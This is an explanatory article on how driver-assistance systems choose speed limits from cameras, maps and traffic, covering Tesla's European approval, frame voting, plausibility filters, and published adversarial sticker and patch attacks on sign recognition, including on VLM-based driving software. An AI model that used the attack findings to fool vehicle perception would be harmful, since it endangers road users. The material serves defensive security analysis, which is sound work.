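Their system instead tracked what the car was doing, using the camera to find lane markings and detect lane changes. It switched between three states. In normal driving, it accepted any speed-limit sign without a supplementary plate. If it detected a limit with an exit arrow underneath, it recorded that an exit was coming but kept ignoring limits with a plate. Once the car had moved into the exit lane, the system accepted only lower limits, so it rejected the 80 and correctly stayed at 50.

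The system used the map only when the last accepted limit had become too old and no road with a different limit ran very close by.

These rules depend on the camera reading the small plates. The system recognized about 90% of the main speed signs but only 80% of the exit-lane plates. When it missed a plate, a car staying on the main road would have taken the exit's limit of 50 as its own. The prototype handled several typical problem situations in real time, but the paper gives no success rate for a long drive. The designers still had to tune the main parameters and consider signs between two adjacent roads.

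The design would also have done nothing against tape on a sign. In normal driving, it accepted a plain sign whatever the map held.

### What is known about production cars

Public descriptions of production systems, such as Euro NCAP's description of the MG ZS, tend to name the sources of the speed limit but not the rule for which one to use when they disagree. Tesla's driving system uses cameras and map data to detect limits, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). Valeo, a French supplier whose engineers worked with Moutarde and colleagues, was developing a system that combined the two in 2009. It wanted the map to supply the limit when another vehicle hid a sign, and the camera to supply temporary limits.

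Whatever rule a car uses to choose between the camera and the map, a clear and fresh sign must be able to override the map in the EU approval tests. Thatcham's British test suggests that this also happens on ordinary roads. A car in that test displayed a limit of 100 mph, which UK map data are unlikely to contain, so a camera reading had probably overruled the map or filled a gap in it.

### Temporary signs and tampered signs

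When a sign contradicts the map, the software can't easily tell whether the sign is new, temporary or altered. A car that follows the map will ignore an altered sign, but it will also drive through roadworks at the old limit.

An invented example shows why manufacturers and regulators prefer the sign. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 1,000 conflicts between the camera and the map. In 700 of them the sign is right, because a road crew put it up after the last map update. In 299 the camera has made a mistake, and in one somebody has altered the sign. If the cars always follow the sign, they get 300 limits wrong. If they always follow the map, they block the one attack but get 700 wrong.

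This count gives all errors equal weight, but some are more dangerous than others. Obeying a false 85 where the limit is 35 could kill someone, while obeying a false 50 where the limit is 60 mostly annoys the driver. A car could therefore use the lower of the camera's and the map's values, much as Bargeton's system did in the exit lane. It would slow down for the roadworks and keep to 35 when tape makes the sign read as 85.

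But taking the lower value has drawbacks. If the authorities raise a limit, the car will stay too slow until its map is updated. A fake 30 sign on a motorway will make it brake in fast traffic. The car could also fail the EU test if the test sign shows a higher limit than the map, because the display has to match the sign.

A better compromise is for the car to display the new speed limit at once but wait for the driver to confirm it before the cruise control speeds up. Neither the UN rules for assisted driving nor Euro NCAP's criteria prohibit this. However, it relies on the driver to notice that 85 is wrong, which is harder for someone who has learned to trust the display.

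### The Belgian test of Tesla's system

A car can also read a genuine sign correctly and still display a higher limit. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, found this in July 2026 when it tested the system Tesla then sold in Europe as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. The group drove about 400 km over three days, concentrating on 30 km/h zones, residential zones and streets where cyclists have priority.

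*Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (johanna.be, 2026) reports that the car's screen showed the driver a wrong limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested. In many cases, the car recognized the 30 km/h sign correctly but then displayed a limit of 50. In the Brussels region, the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h sections, and averaged 44 km/h on the sections where it did so. In residential zones, it exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 42% of cases.

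The camera had read the 30 sign correctly wherever the screen showed it, so the fault lay in a later step, but the cause is still unknown. The software may have used a map limit of 50 instead, ended the sign's effect too early or classified the sign as not applying to the car. All three would look the same on the screen, and only Tesla's internal data could distinguish them. If the map was responsible, the result shows how letting a map overrule genuine signs can produce the wrong limit.

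Tesla's own results look very different. Its *Article 39*, a collection of studies supporting its application for European approval, reports that the system passed 196 of 199 tests on "living streets", low-speed zones where pedestrians have priority, and 649 of 652 in school zones. Tesla ran these tests between June and November 2025 in six cities outside Belgium, so the software and the signs were not the same. Tesla also counted a test as failed when its safety driver intervened, and a driver might not intervene when the car does 28 in a 20 zone. Johanna.be measured the speed itself, so its figures are more relevant here, although it is a campaign group and its sample was small.

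The group had sent its report to the Flemish transport ministry and to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that had granted the first European approval. According to Claims Journal, RDW told Reuters it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. A spokesperson for the ministry called the product "a learning system" and said the driver remained fully responsible. The driver does have that legal responsibility, but one who doesn't know the street has little reason to doubt a displayed limit of 50. Tesla did not respond to Reuters.

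### Tesla's request to exceed the detected limit

Tesla also asked for an exemption from the UN rules for assisted driving that would let the car choose a speed to suit the surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". It was one of five exemptions the company sought. The change would, in effect, make the speed of other cars a third source that can override both the camera and the map.

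Tesla argues that this corrects wrong limits. If the car has picked up 50 from an exit sign while everyone around it is doing 120, staying at 50 is dangerous. To support this, it analysed 708 randomly selected moments when its European test cars were driving above the detected limit with at least one other vehicle nearby. In 668 of the 680 cases left after it removed those at low speed, or 98%, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. In the other 12 it was slightly faster than the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

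These figures show that the car kept up with traffic without overtaking most of it. The study compares the car's speed with that of other cars, not with the legal limit, so the figures do not show that the detected limits were wrong. If the limit was right and everyone was speeding, the car was speeding too. The sample also leaves out empty roads, where there is no traffic for comparison. Johanna.be measured its highest averages in 30 zones where traffic flowed freely. The exemption concerns only speeds above the detected limit, so it does not address the error when a car detects 50 in a 30 zone.

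RDW approved the system in April 2026. The European version had Contextual Max Speed, which adjusted to the flow of traffic, and Speed Offset, which let the driver allow speeds up to 50% above the limit. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of the authority's own test runs and says it has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. It does not discuss the speed exemption. It also reports about 24 million km of driving in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but speeding through a 30 zone without a crash may not count as a relevant incident.

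The Swedish Transport Administration recommended that the responsible EU committee vote against approval unless Tesla removed the speeding function, according to Just Auto. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the safety council ETSC asked governments to reject both functions. Germany was willing to accept an offset of up to 10%, arguing that small excesses can sometimes smooth traffic flow, Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*.

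Tesla itself then asked for a lower cap. RDW approved a reduction from 50% to 10% on 3 November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) that the offset now resets to zero each time the car starts and that the other speed functions are off by default. The system's European name also changed to Tesla Assisted Driving.

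The lower cap limits deliberate speeding but does not correct a wrong limit. If the car detects a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, a 10% offset allows 55 km/h, while the old cap allowed 75 km/h. EU governments may vote on approval for the whole Union on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), and Tesla needs the support of at least 15 countries.

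## Requiring agreement across video frames

A car travelling at 50 km/h and filming at 15 frames per second captures about 54 frames of a speed-limit sign that becomes readable 50 metres ahead. The software can therefore check the readings against each other before it compares the result with the map. This needs no extra sensor. It works well against errors that come and go, but poorly against a sign that looks wrong throughout the approach.

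### Detection, tracking and voting

The detector works on one frame at a time. It draws a box around each sign and reports the sign's type, but doesn't record whether the same sign was in the previous frame. A tracker links a sign's boxes across frames to form a track. It uses a box's recent movement to predict where the box should be in the next frame, then matches it with the new box that overlaps the prediction most.

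*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) describes how a tracker deletes a track only after a set number of frames without a matching detection, so that an occasional miss doesn't erase a real object. The software then collects the values read along the track and accepts one if it appears in enough frames.

*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* describes the agreement rule used by the work-zone system that missed almost half of its test signs. The system must track a sign continuously for at least 15 frames, and at least 80% of the readings, or 12 out of 15, must give the same limit. It runs at about 15 frames per second on a small computer in the car, so collecting 15 frames takes about one second.

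### Random errors and lasting ones

Suppose each frame has a probability p of giving one particular wrong value, and the frames err independently. The probability that the wrong value passes the vote in a window of 15 frames is

P = Σ C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 12 to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 15. A slow approach gives the wrong value several chances, so the table also shows the probability that it passes in at least one of five separate windows, or 75 frames.

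| Probability of the wrong value in each frame | Passes one window | Passes at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 in 10 billion | 2 in a billion |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 94% | almost 100% |

The vote favours whichever limit the camera reads most often, whether or not it is the true one. It removes almost every error if the camera is wrong in one frame out of ten, but if a sticker makes the camera misread nine frames out of ten, the false limit passes 94% of the time at the first attempt.

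The figure of 3 in 10 billion is also far too low for ordinary errors, because errors in real frames aren't independent. At 15 frames per second, frames are 67 milliseconds apart, so glare that spoils one will usually spoil the next. Suppose that on one approach in 100, the light makes the camera give the same wrong value in 90% of the frames. This alone would let a false limit through on about 0.9% of all approaches, tens of millions of times the original figure.

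Voting handles brief disturbances well. A reflection that lasts a fifth of a second spoils three frames. A sign that an attacker projects for half a second appears in seven or eight frames, too few to pass the vote.

Computed patterns vary in how long they fool a camera. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) measured this on driving software built around vision-language models, which process images and text together. The failures lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, and the paper concludes that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop such attacks. A run of eight frames would not meet a rule requiring 12 out of 15 to agree, so a longer window does help against an unstable attack. It helps much less against something like McAfee's tape, which looks much the same in every frame.

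### Missed signs and lost metres

A strict vote also rejects correct readings. By the same formula, a sign that the camera reads correctly in 70% of frames passes the vote in a single window only 30% of the time. This helps explain why the work-zone system missed so many signs, although only one of its detections was false. Repeated signs made up for some of the misses. In nine of the ten test drives, the system recognized a limit the first or second time one appeared.

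Voting fails in a different way on electronic signs. Their LEDs flicker faster than the eye can see, so a camera may catch only some of them lit in each frame. The work-zone system read all three message boards it filmed clearly, but none of the four that came out blurred or incomplete. Its designers tried merging two or three successive frames to fill in the missing strokes. The merged images looked better to people, but the text-reading software couldn't read them reliably because neighbouring frames often lacked the same strokes. Frames further apart showed the board from angles too different to merge.

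The delay matters most at high speed. At 130 km/h a car travels 36 metres per second, so a 15-frame window at 15 frames per second covers 36 metres of road. If the sign becomes readable at 50 metres, the car has 1.4 seconds and about 20 frames before it passes. If a lorry blocks the view for half a second in the middle of that time, no complete window remains and the car misses the sign. At 50 km/h, the same half-second would leave plenty of frames.

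The delay does no harm if the vote finishes before the car reaches the sign, because the limit only applies from that point. The EU approval tests guarantee a clear view of only one second, which is just long enough for this rule. A camera running at 30 frames per second would need only half a second and 18 metres to capture 15 frames, but those frames would be more alike and so provide weaker evidence.

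Some systems smooth their evidence instead of counting votes. To decide whether the car is in a work zone at all, the same system keeps a running score:

new score = 0.3 × evidence in this frame + 0.7 × previous score

The system declares a work zone when the score rises above 0.70 and ends it only when the score falls below 0.45. If the evidence jumps from 0 to 1, the score crosses 0.70 in the fourth frame. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the result from flickering when the evidence hovers around one value. Together, the smoothing and the double threshold cut false alarms from 7.8 to 4.2 per hour. The timing remained poor, with the system recognizing that it had entered a work zone 4.7 seconds early or late on average, or about 100 metres at 80 km/h. Part of that error arises because it is hard to say exactly where a work zone begins.

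### Four cars and thirty attacks

After the vote, the car has to store the limit until it reaches the sign. While testing whether published hiding attacks work on production vehicles, Wang and colleagues found how long cars store it.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars, each a different model from this list: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The list includes one model they didn't test, because they had agreed with the manufacturers to keep the tested cars anonymous. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed-limit signs, and one recognized both, which makes five pairs of car and sign.

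For each pair, the team tried three attacks that put printed stickers on a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The manufacturers keep their software secret, so the team computed each attack on two publicly available detection models and hoped it would also work on the cars. This gave 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. A car drove towards each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. All the cars recognized the unaltered signs every time.

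Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% on unfamiliar models. The table lists the attacks by abbreviation, and FTE is the one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
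| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best published result failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed production vehicle. Only one car missed altered stop signs. It was also the only one that recognized both stop and speed-limit signs, and it still read the altered speed-limit signs correctly.

The team then looked for a reason and found the spatial memorization described earlier. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for 60 seconds after it disappeared, the longest gap tested, and the sign had to be visible for only one second. The fourth, which recognized only stop signs, no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds, the shortest gap. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds after it disappears from view.

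### Why faking a sign is easier than hiding one

A car with this kind of memory remembers a sign after detecting it once, so an attack that hides the sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. For the same reason, a fake sign needs to fool the car only once.

Wang and colleagues put this into two formulas. If a sign is detectable from a distance d, the car drives at speed v, and it needs a time t to memorize a sign, it has m = d / (v × t) chances to do so. Let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rates at those moments. Then, if the moments are independent,

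probability of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) has two seconds to read a sign that is detectable from 30 metres. With a memorizing time of 0.2 seconds, it has ten chances to read the sign. If the attack has a 50% chance of working each time, the probability of hiding a real sign is 0.1%, and the probability of faking one is 99.9%.

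Assuming independence exaggerates the difference here too, because a sticker that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19. If the sticker either worked at all ten moments or failed at all ten, both probabilities would be 50%, so the true values lie between 50% and the figures for independent moments.

The team also applied the formulas to measured success rates for stop signs, at speeds of 25 to 35 mph, this time giving the attacker full knowledge of the detection model.

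| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Success against a car with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE did so badly because it worked in only 3.1% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from the sign. A car with sign memory would almost certainly have recognized the sign in that range, however well the attack worked at other distances.

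SIB includes both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model and success was measured per frame, hiding succeeded about three times as often as appearing. With sign memory, however, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%. On unfamiliar models, the figures were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

Even ordinary tracking makes hiding an object difficult. *ControlLoc* (2024) reports that an attack on the detector alone must achieve 98% success over 60 consecutive frames, so the paper's own attack also targets the tracker. In a road test for *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a car approached a stop sign altered with a pattern from 50 metres, and the pattern fooled its object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A car that remembers signs would still have known about the stop sign if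 the detector had recognized it for long enough at any other point.

The result of an altering attack depends on which reading a car keeps when its readings of a sign change, and the manufacturers have not made that public. Suppose a car reads an altered 35 sign as 35 from far away and as 85 close up. If the later reading replaces the earlier one, the driver gets 85. If the first reading stands, the driver gets 35, but an attacker could aim for a pattern that works at long range. Wang and colleagues described both possibilities but did not test which one the cars use.

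### How far the results reach

Sign memory doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed on the cars. The one car without a long memory resisted all six stop sign attacks, while the car that two of them fooled had a long memory. With only four cars, this may be chance, but differences between the manufacturers' detection software probably matter as well.

The low speed also made the signs harder to hide. At 5 mph, a car takes more than 13 seconds to cover 30 metres. With a memorizing time of 0.2 seconds, it gets 67 chances to see the sign, compared with ten at 54 km/h and five at 108 km/h. If a hiding attack works half the time, the probability that it works at every chance is practically zero at 5 mph but 3% at 108 km/h. A hiding attack that failed in the parking structure might therefore work on a fast road.

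Three runs per combination is a small sample, since an attack with a true success rate of 63% would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. The team replies that each run contained many separate chances to detect the sign, that the results never varied, and that more runs would have taken so long that the light would have changed. These points are fair, but the success rate for any single combination remains uncertain.

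The most important gap is that the team tested only attacks that hide signs on the cars. The high success rates for fake signs come from the formulas and from detection models in the laboratory. Those rates also depend on how easily a car stores a sign in memory, which voting affects.

If a sign reading must pass a 15-frame vote before the car memorizes it, a fake that works in half of the frames has only an 8.5% chance of getting through in five windows. But the same vote helps an attacker who wants to hide a sign. If a sticker hides a genuine sign in half of the frames, and those frames count as votes against the sign, the car misses it more than 90% of the time. Without the vote, one correct reading would have been enough. A manufacturer could reduce this trade-off by accepting a lower limit after a few frames and requiring more agreement before accepting a higher one. That would protect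 against tape that turns 35 into 85, but it would also make it easier to get a car to accept a false 30 on a motorway.

### Detectors that look for inconsistency

As well as outvoting false readings across frames, researchers have built attack detectors that raise an alarm when something changes from frame to frame in a way that real objects do not.

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to the image itself. It estimates how each part of the picture moves between frames, uses this to construct what the current frame should look like, and compares the vision model's output on the constructed and real frames. An attack that depends on exact pixel values tends to fail on the constructed frame. Xiao and colleagues report that detection takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, and that the detection rate stayed almost the same against an adaptive attacker who had access to the detector.

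That result doesn't carry over to stickers. The study's attacks were digital changes small enough to be hard to see, whereas a sticker moves with its sign, so its motion from frame to frame is regular. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) make this criticism in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, which proposes a detector called PercepGuard.

PercepGuard examines an object's track, the sequence of boxes around it from frame to frame, and ignores the pixels. A neural network predicts the type of object from how the boxes move and change shape. If the camera's software reports a person but the boxes move like a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs about five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. A car at 130 km/h travels six metres in that time.

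Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard on BDD100K, a large collection of real driving videos, with attacks that made a car look like a person. It detected over 99% of attacks by someone unaware of it, with false alarms on 5% of normal objects. When the attacker also optimized against PercepGuard, detection fell to 85.67% with the largest patch, and to 42.35% when the attacker could alter everything in view except the sky. In a simulator, adding the car's speed and its speed relative to the object raised detection of the patch attack to 99%, because a person does not keep pace with a car at 40 mph. The false-alarm rate in the simulator was about 8%. On real roads and in a parking garage, with a monitor or projector supplying the false images, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

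Other researchers have found weaker results. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 altered sequences and measured an F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.781 out of 1. The paper's own rival method scored slightly higher. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacked cameras that follow a single moving target, and PercepGuard detected one version of the attack only 2.8% of the time, which is lower than its original false-alarm rate on normal objects.

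A more basic weakness of the design is that a sign's track contains almost no information about the speed limit printed on it. A 35 sign and an 85 sign have the same shape and cross the image in the same way. PercepGuard can still recognize that a stop sign on the back of a moving truck is false, since real stop signs stand still, and it did so in every such attack in the road experiments.

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) monitors the car's own movement instead. A car that recognizes a stop sign, loses it and finds it again brakes unevenly. The system predicts the car's position and speed from its recent motion and compares the prediction with satellite and motion-sensor data. A large difference triggers a warning. If the differences keep adding up, the system reports an attack.

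In simulation, Han and colleagues' system, VisionGuard, detected every attack they tried, usually 5 to 6.5 seconds into a ten-second run. They also drove a small robot vehicle towards real and altered stop signs 30 times at 18 km/h. VisionGuard again detected every attack, and its false-alarm rate was 0% for normal signs on the left and 3.3% for those on the right. Heavy rain, dense fog and a very bumpy road also caused false alarms, because the camera lost sight of genuine signs.

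They argue that nobody can make an attack that stays consistent throughout the approach, but they did not test one. They offer a proof that the probability of fooling the camera in every frame falls exponentially with the number of frames, which is plausible for computed patterns. At 90% per frame, the probability of fooling all 70 frames of an approach is 0.06%. But an attacker doesn't need to fool every frame. If the system accepts a reading when 12 out of 15 frames agree, the same 90% is enough to pass about 94% of the time.

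Sign memory also makes it harder for VisionGuard to detect misread speed limits. The camera's reading may switch between 35 and 85 during the approach, but a car that changes its limit only at the sign doesn't change speed with each reading. It speeds up smoothly, as it would for a real 85 sign, so VisionGuard has little unusual movement to detect.

Some newer work uses a language model to reason about a sequence of frames. In a case from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), the software labelled a sign as a stop sign in three frames, and then the attacker changed the label to a speed limit. The language model detected the change and slowed the car in case it had to stop. This worked because the first three frames were labelled correctly. Tape that is already on a sign when the sign comes into view may leave no correct reading for comparison.

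Other designs add a second view. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a detector on images taken at two successive moments by three cameras with overlapping views. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) combines frame sequences with two fields of view for American signs and traffic lights. A second camera can expose a pattern that works only from one angle, or interference with a single lens. It is less useful against a changed digit on the sign, because both cameras see the same change.

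## Rules that reject an impossible speed limit

If tape makes a sign read 85 in every video frame, voting across frames will not catch the error, but 85 mph may still be an impossible limit for that road. A plausibility check rejects a reading, or marks it as doubtful, when it conflicts with the law, the type of road, the vehicle or the surroundings. The check does not depend on how the wrong value arose, so it works equally well against tampering, dirt and software errors.

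The rules below are ordered from most to least reliable. The car can discard a reading that breaks a reliable rule, but should only be more cautious when a reading breaks a weak one.

### Limits that exist in the country

The legal-value rule discards any number that is not on a list of the speed limits used in the country. The European Commission's sign catalogue provides most of this list for EU countries. Numbered signs run from 30 to 120 km/h in Belgium and from 20 to 130 km/h in Czechia, in steps of ten. The list must also include limits set by signs without a number. In Bulgaria, numbered signs go up to 130 km/h, but the sign at the start of a motorway sets a limit of 140 km/h for cars, which a filter built only from numbered signs would reject.

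Stickers on the back of other vehicles are one likely source of the illegal values in Thatcham's British test. A driver on a cycling forum (*In car speed detectors*, 2025) complains that his car often shows 100 mph on the motorway, and suspects that the camera reads the 100 km/h stickers on coaches. Readings of 5 or 10 mph may come from car parks and private sites, where such signs are common.

The rule rejects a sticker only if its number is not a legal limit. According to *Speed Limit stickers*, a thread on a lorry drivers' forum, French lorries carry discs showing 60, 80 and 90, and Italian ones carry 70 and 80 inside a red border. All of these are ordinary limits in km/h, so a car following an Italian lorry on a motorway could take 80 as the limit.

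British law provides no fixed list of speed limits for a filter to use. *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* (2016) allow the numerals on a speed-limit sign to vary. Auto Express' *UK speed limits* states that authorities lower limits only in steps of 10 mph, which suggests a list from 20 to 70 mph. But an article reprinted on Issuu mentions a 15 mph limit in the Welsh village of Talysarn. If that is correct, a filter that accepts only multiples of ten would reject a real limit.

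### Limits that fit the road

The road-class rule checks whether the limit is normal for the type of road shown on the map. The Department for Transport's *Setting local speed limits* (2024) lists three national limits for England: 30 mph on roads with street lighting, 60 on single carriageways and 70 on dual carriageways and motorways. A reading of 70 on a single carriageway is almost certainly wrong, but 40 could be right on any of these roads because authorities can set local limits that differ from the national ones.

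Nagao and Kashani (2020) give an example of a stricter rule in *Systems and methods for avoiding misrecognition of traffic signs and signals*, a patent assigned to the car-parts supplier DENSO. Under this rule, no speed-limit sign in a residential area can show more than 25 mph. The rule would block a reading of 85, but also a genuine 35 if the map classed the street as residential.

The car should not judge the type of road by its appearance alone. In Britain, street lighting triggers the lower default limit, so a road lined with houses but without lamps may have the national limit, as *To the Limit* points out. A rural road with lamps may have a 30 mph limit. The rule therefore relies on the map to identify the type of road correctly, so it is less independent of the map than it seems.

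### Limits that apply to the vehicle

The same sign can set different limits for different vehicles. In the EU catalogue, a Czech 130 sign means 130 for a car but 80 for a lorry over 3.5 tonnes. The vehicle rule converts the number or discards the sign based on the vehicle's category, any trailer and the sign's supplementary plate. According to one manual, ManualsLib's *Speed limit recognition*, the system it describes does not display limits for heavy goods vehicles.

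This rule is reliable when the car knows what it is towing and can read the plate. Volvo Cars' *Road Sign Information limitations* warns that the system may mistake some bike carriers plugged into the trailer socket for a trailer and show the wrong limit. That error would occur even with nothing wrong with the sign or the camera.

A related test checks whether the sign applies to the car's path. The system described in the patent *Device and method for traffic sign recognition*, available on uspto.report, tells the driver about an exit-ramp sign only if the car is turning off onto the ramp. According to a carmaker's manual on ManualsLib, the display may show a limit from a sign at the junction of a side road and the main road. Such a limit often passes the legal-value rule because it is a real limit for a different road.

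### Changes that road authorities make

The step rule compares the new limit with the previous one, but large steps are common. A driver leaving an English village may go straight from 30 to 60 mph, because the Department for Transport recommends a transitional limit of 40 or 50 mph only occasionally. *Speed limits*, the British government's summary, lists 20 mph as the default in built-up areas in Wales, so the step there can be 40 mph. A rule that allowed steps of only 20 mph would reject correct readings at many village exits.

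The distance between changes in the speed limit is another clue. The English guidance says that a limit should generally cover at least 600 metres, which takes 22 seconds to drive at 60 mph, so a new limit 100 metres after the last one is suspicious. But the guidance allows 300 metres in some cases and does not bind local authorities.

Both tests depend on the previous limit being right. Suppose the limit falls from 70 to 50 and then to 30 mph, and the car misses the 50 sign. The genuine 30 sign now looks like a sudden drop of 40 mph. If the car rejects it, the missed sign has caused a second error.

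### Limits that fit the road ahead and the traffic

The English guidance tells authorities not to use speed limits for isolated hazards such as a bend, so a sharp bend is not a good reason to doubt a limit of 60. The legal limit can stay at 60 through a bend that most cars should take at 30. The car can slow down for the bend, but it should not change the limit on the display. British signs may also show an advisory maximum speed at a bend, according to *Speed limit signs*, and a camera must not mistake this for a new limit.

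Some production cars already check signs against their own speed or sensor data. According to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, the car displays a stop sign only at about 30 km/h or slower, and a no-entry sign only at about 80 km/h or slower. The stop-sign rule prevents false stop signs on motorways, but a driver approaching a real stop sign at 50 km/h gets no reminder until the car has slowed to about 30 km/h. A Jaguar manual describes comparing wet-weather limits with the rain sensor and wipers.

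Traffic gives the car another reference. Stenneth (2020), in *Method and system for handling misclassification of speed signs*, a patent assigned to the map maker HERE, describes a car that is travelling at 100 km/h when its camera mistakes another road sign for a limit of 70. The method collects the speeds of the cars that reported the same sign in the last 24 hours, provided there were more than three reports. It then calculates how far the sign's value s lies from their mean speed μ, in units of the standard deviation σ:

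z = |μ − s| / σ

reliability = 1 − (1 − 0.7w)^0.9, where w ≈ 1 − e^(−1/z)

The full formula for w has a second factor for the number of reports and the spread of speeds, but this factor is close to 1 in normal traffic with the patent's initial settings. If the reliability is above 0.3, the car accepts the sign. Otherwise, it uses the map's limit.

With these numbers, the car accepts a sign if its limit is within about 1.6 standard deviations of the mean speed. If the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, it accepts limits from about 84 to 116. The false 70 has a z of 3 and a reliability of 0.18, so the car rejects it.

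The method assumes that drivers know the real limit and roughly keep to it, but at roadworks they often don't. If a genuine temporary limit is 50 but drivers average 75 with a standard deviation of 10, z is 2.5 and the car goes back to the map's higher limit. The method also becomes less useful as more cars set their speed from signs, because cars that follow a false limit pull the average towards it.

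Stenneth limits the method to major roads and excludes rush hours and accidents, when speed is a poor indicator of the limit. A car could not use it on a city street with speed bumps and stop signs. Another patent application, *Method and Arrangement for Validating Speed Limit Information for a Road Vehicle* by Berger, Israelsson and colleagues, also checks candidate limits against observed vehicle movements.

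### What the car should do with a doubtful limit

The car can discard the reading, show it marked as uncertain, show it without letting it control the speed, or ask the driver. Discarding suits a speed limit that does not exist in the country, but not one that is just unusual, because a car that discards unusual limits could fail the EU tests.

EU law also lets a car show doubt in only a few cases, because the question mark is meant for signs that are missing, obstructed or ambiguous. A clear sign with a surprising number does not obviously qualify.

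Separating the display from the speed control is more practical, and some cars already do it. Renault's *Detection of road signs* describes a driver adjusting the cruise-control setting to the displayed limit. According to a Mercedes-Benz manual, the display may show two speed limits, but the car sends only the left-hand one to the limiter.

Nagao and Kashani propose a much harsher response. If a sign fails their checks, the car tells the driver that someone has attacked the vehicle and switches off some of its automated functions until a workshop has serviced it. They were concerned with hackers who tamper with the car's software, for example through the diagnostic port. But their main method also requires the sign to be in a database of known positions so, if applied literally, it could switch off those functions when the car reads a new roadworks sign.

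### Why a rise needs more evidence than a fall

Accepting a false high limit is usually far more dangerous than rejecting a genuine one. The car should accept a reading only if its probability of being right exceeds

(cost of accepting a false limit) / (cost of accepting a false limit + cost of rejecting a true one)

If accepting a false rise in the limit is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a genuine one, the car needs to be 95% sure before it speeds up. For a fall, missing a genuine lower limit is usually worse than obeying a false one. If it is five times as harmful, the car needs to be only 17% sure before it slows down. These ratios are invented, but any reasonable choice would still give different thresholds for rises and falls.

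A false low limit can also be dangerous. According to Awan, Thatcham warned that implausible limits can cause harsh braking when adaptive cruise control uses them. A car travelling at 130 km/h might have another car one second, or 36 metres, behind it. If the first car reads a false 30 km/h limit and slows at 3 metres per second squared, the second car will hit it after 4.9 seconds, at a speed difference of 53 km/h, unless the driver behind reacts. If the first car slows at only 1 metre per second squared, the driver behind has 8.5 seconds before a collision. The car should therefore ease off rather than brake when the evidence for a lower limit is weak.

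When cruise control is on, EU law allows the car to give a visual and audible warning instead of slowing down.

### The filter as pseudocode

This version combines the rules. The car keeps the old limit until the filter has finished.

```
check(new, old):
    doubt = false

    # Legal value
    if new is not in legal_limits(country, region, unit, date):
        if the list is up to date:
            discard new; return
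        doubt = true

    # Road class
    if new is outside usual_range(road_class):
        doubt = true

    # Vehicle and path
    if the sign is for other vehicles or another road:
        discard new; return

    # Step
    if |new - old| > largest_usual_step:
        doubt = true

    # Traffic, on major roads outside rush hour
    if enough speeds are known and z > 1.6:
        doubt = true

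    # Action
    show new
    if not doubt:
        use new for speed control
    else if new > old:
        keep old for speed control; ask the driver
    else:
        warn the driver; ease off gently
```

The table shows what happens to McAfee's taped sign and to a 30 km/h sign that the camera misreads as 50. In both cases the previous limit matched the true one, the car is on an ordinary town street, and the largest usual step is 40 mph (about 65 km/h).

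| Rule | 35 mph read as 85 | 30 km/h read as 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal value | Depends on the list | Passes |
| Road class | Doubtful | Passes |
| Vehicle and path | Passes | Passes |
| Step | Doubtful (50 mph) | Passes (20 km/h) |
| Traffic | Not used on this street | Not used on this street |
| Result | Car does not speed up | Car accepts 50 |

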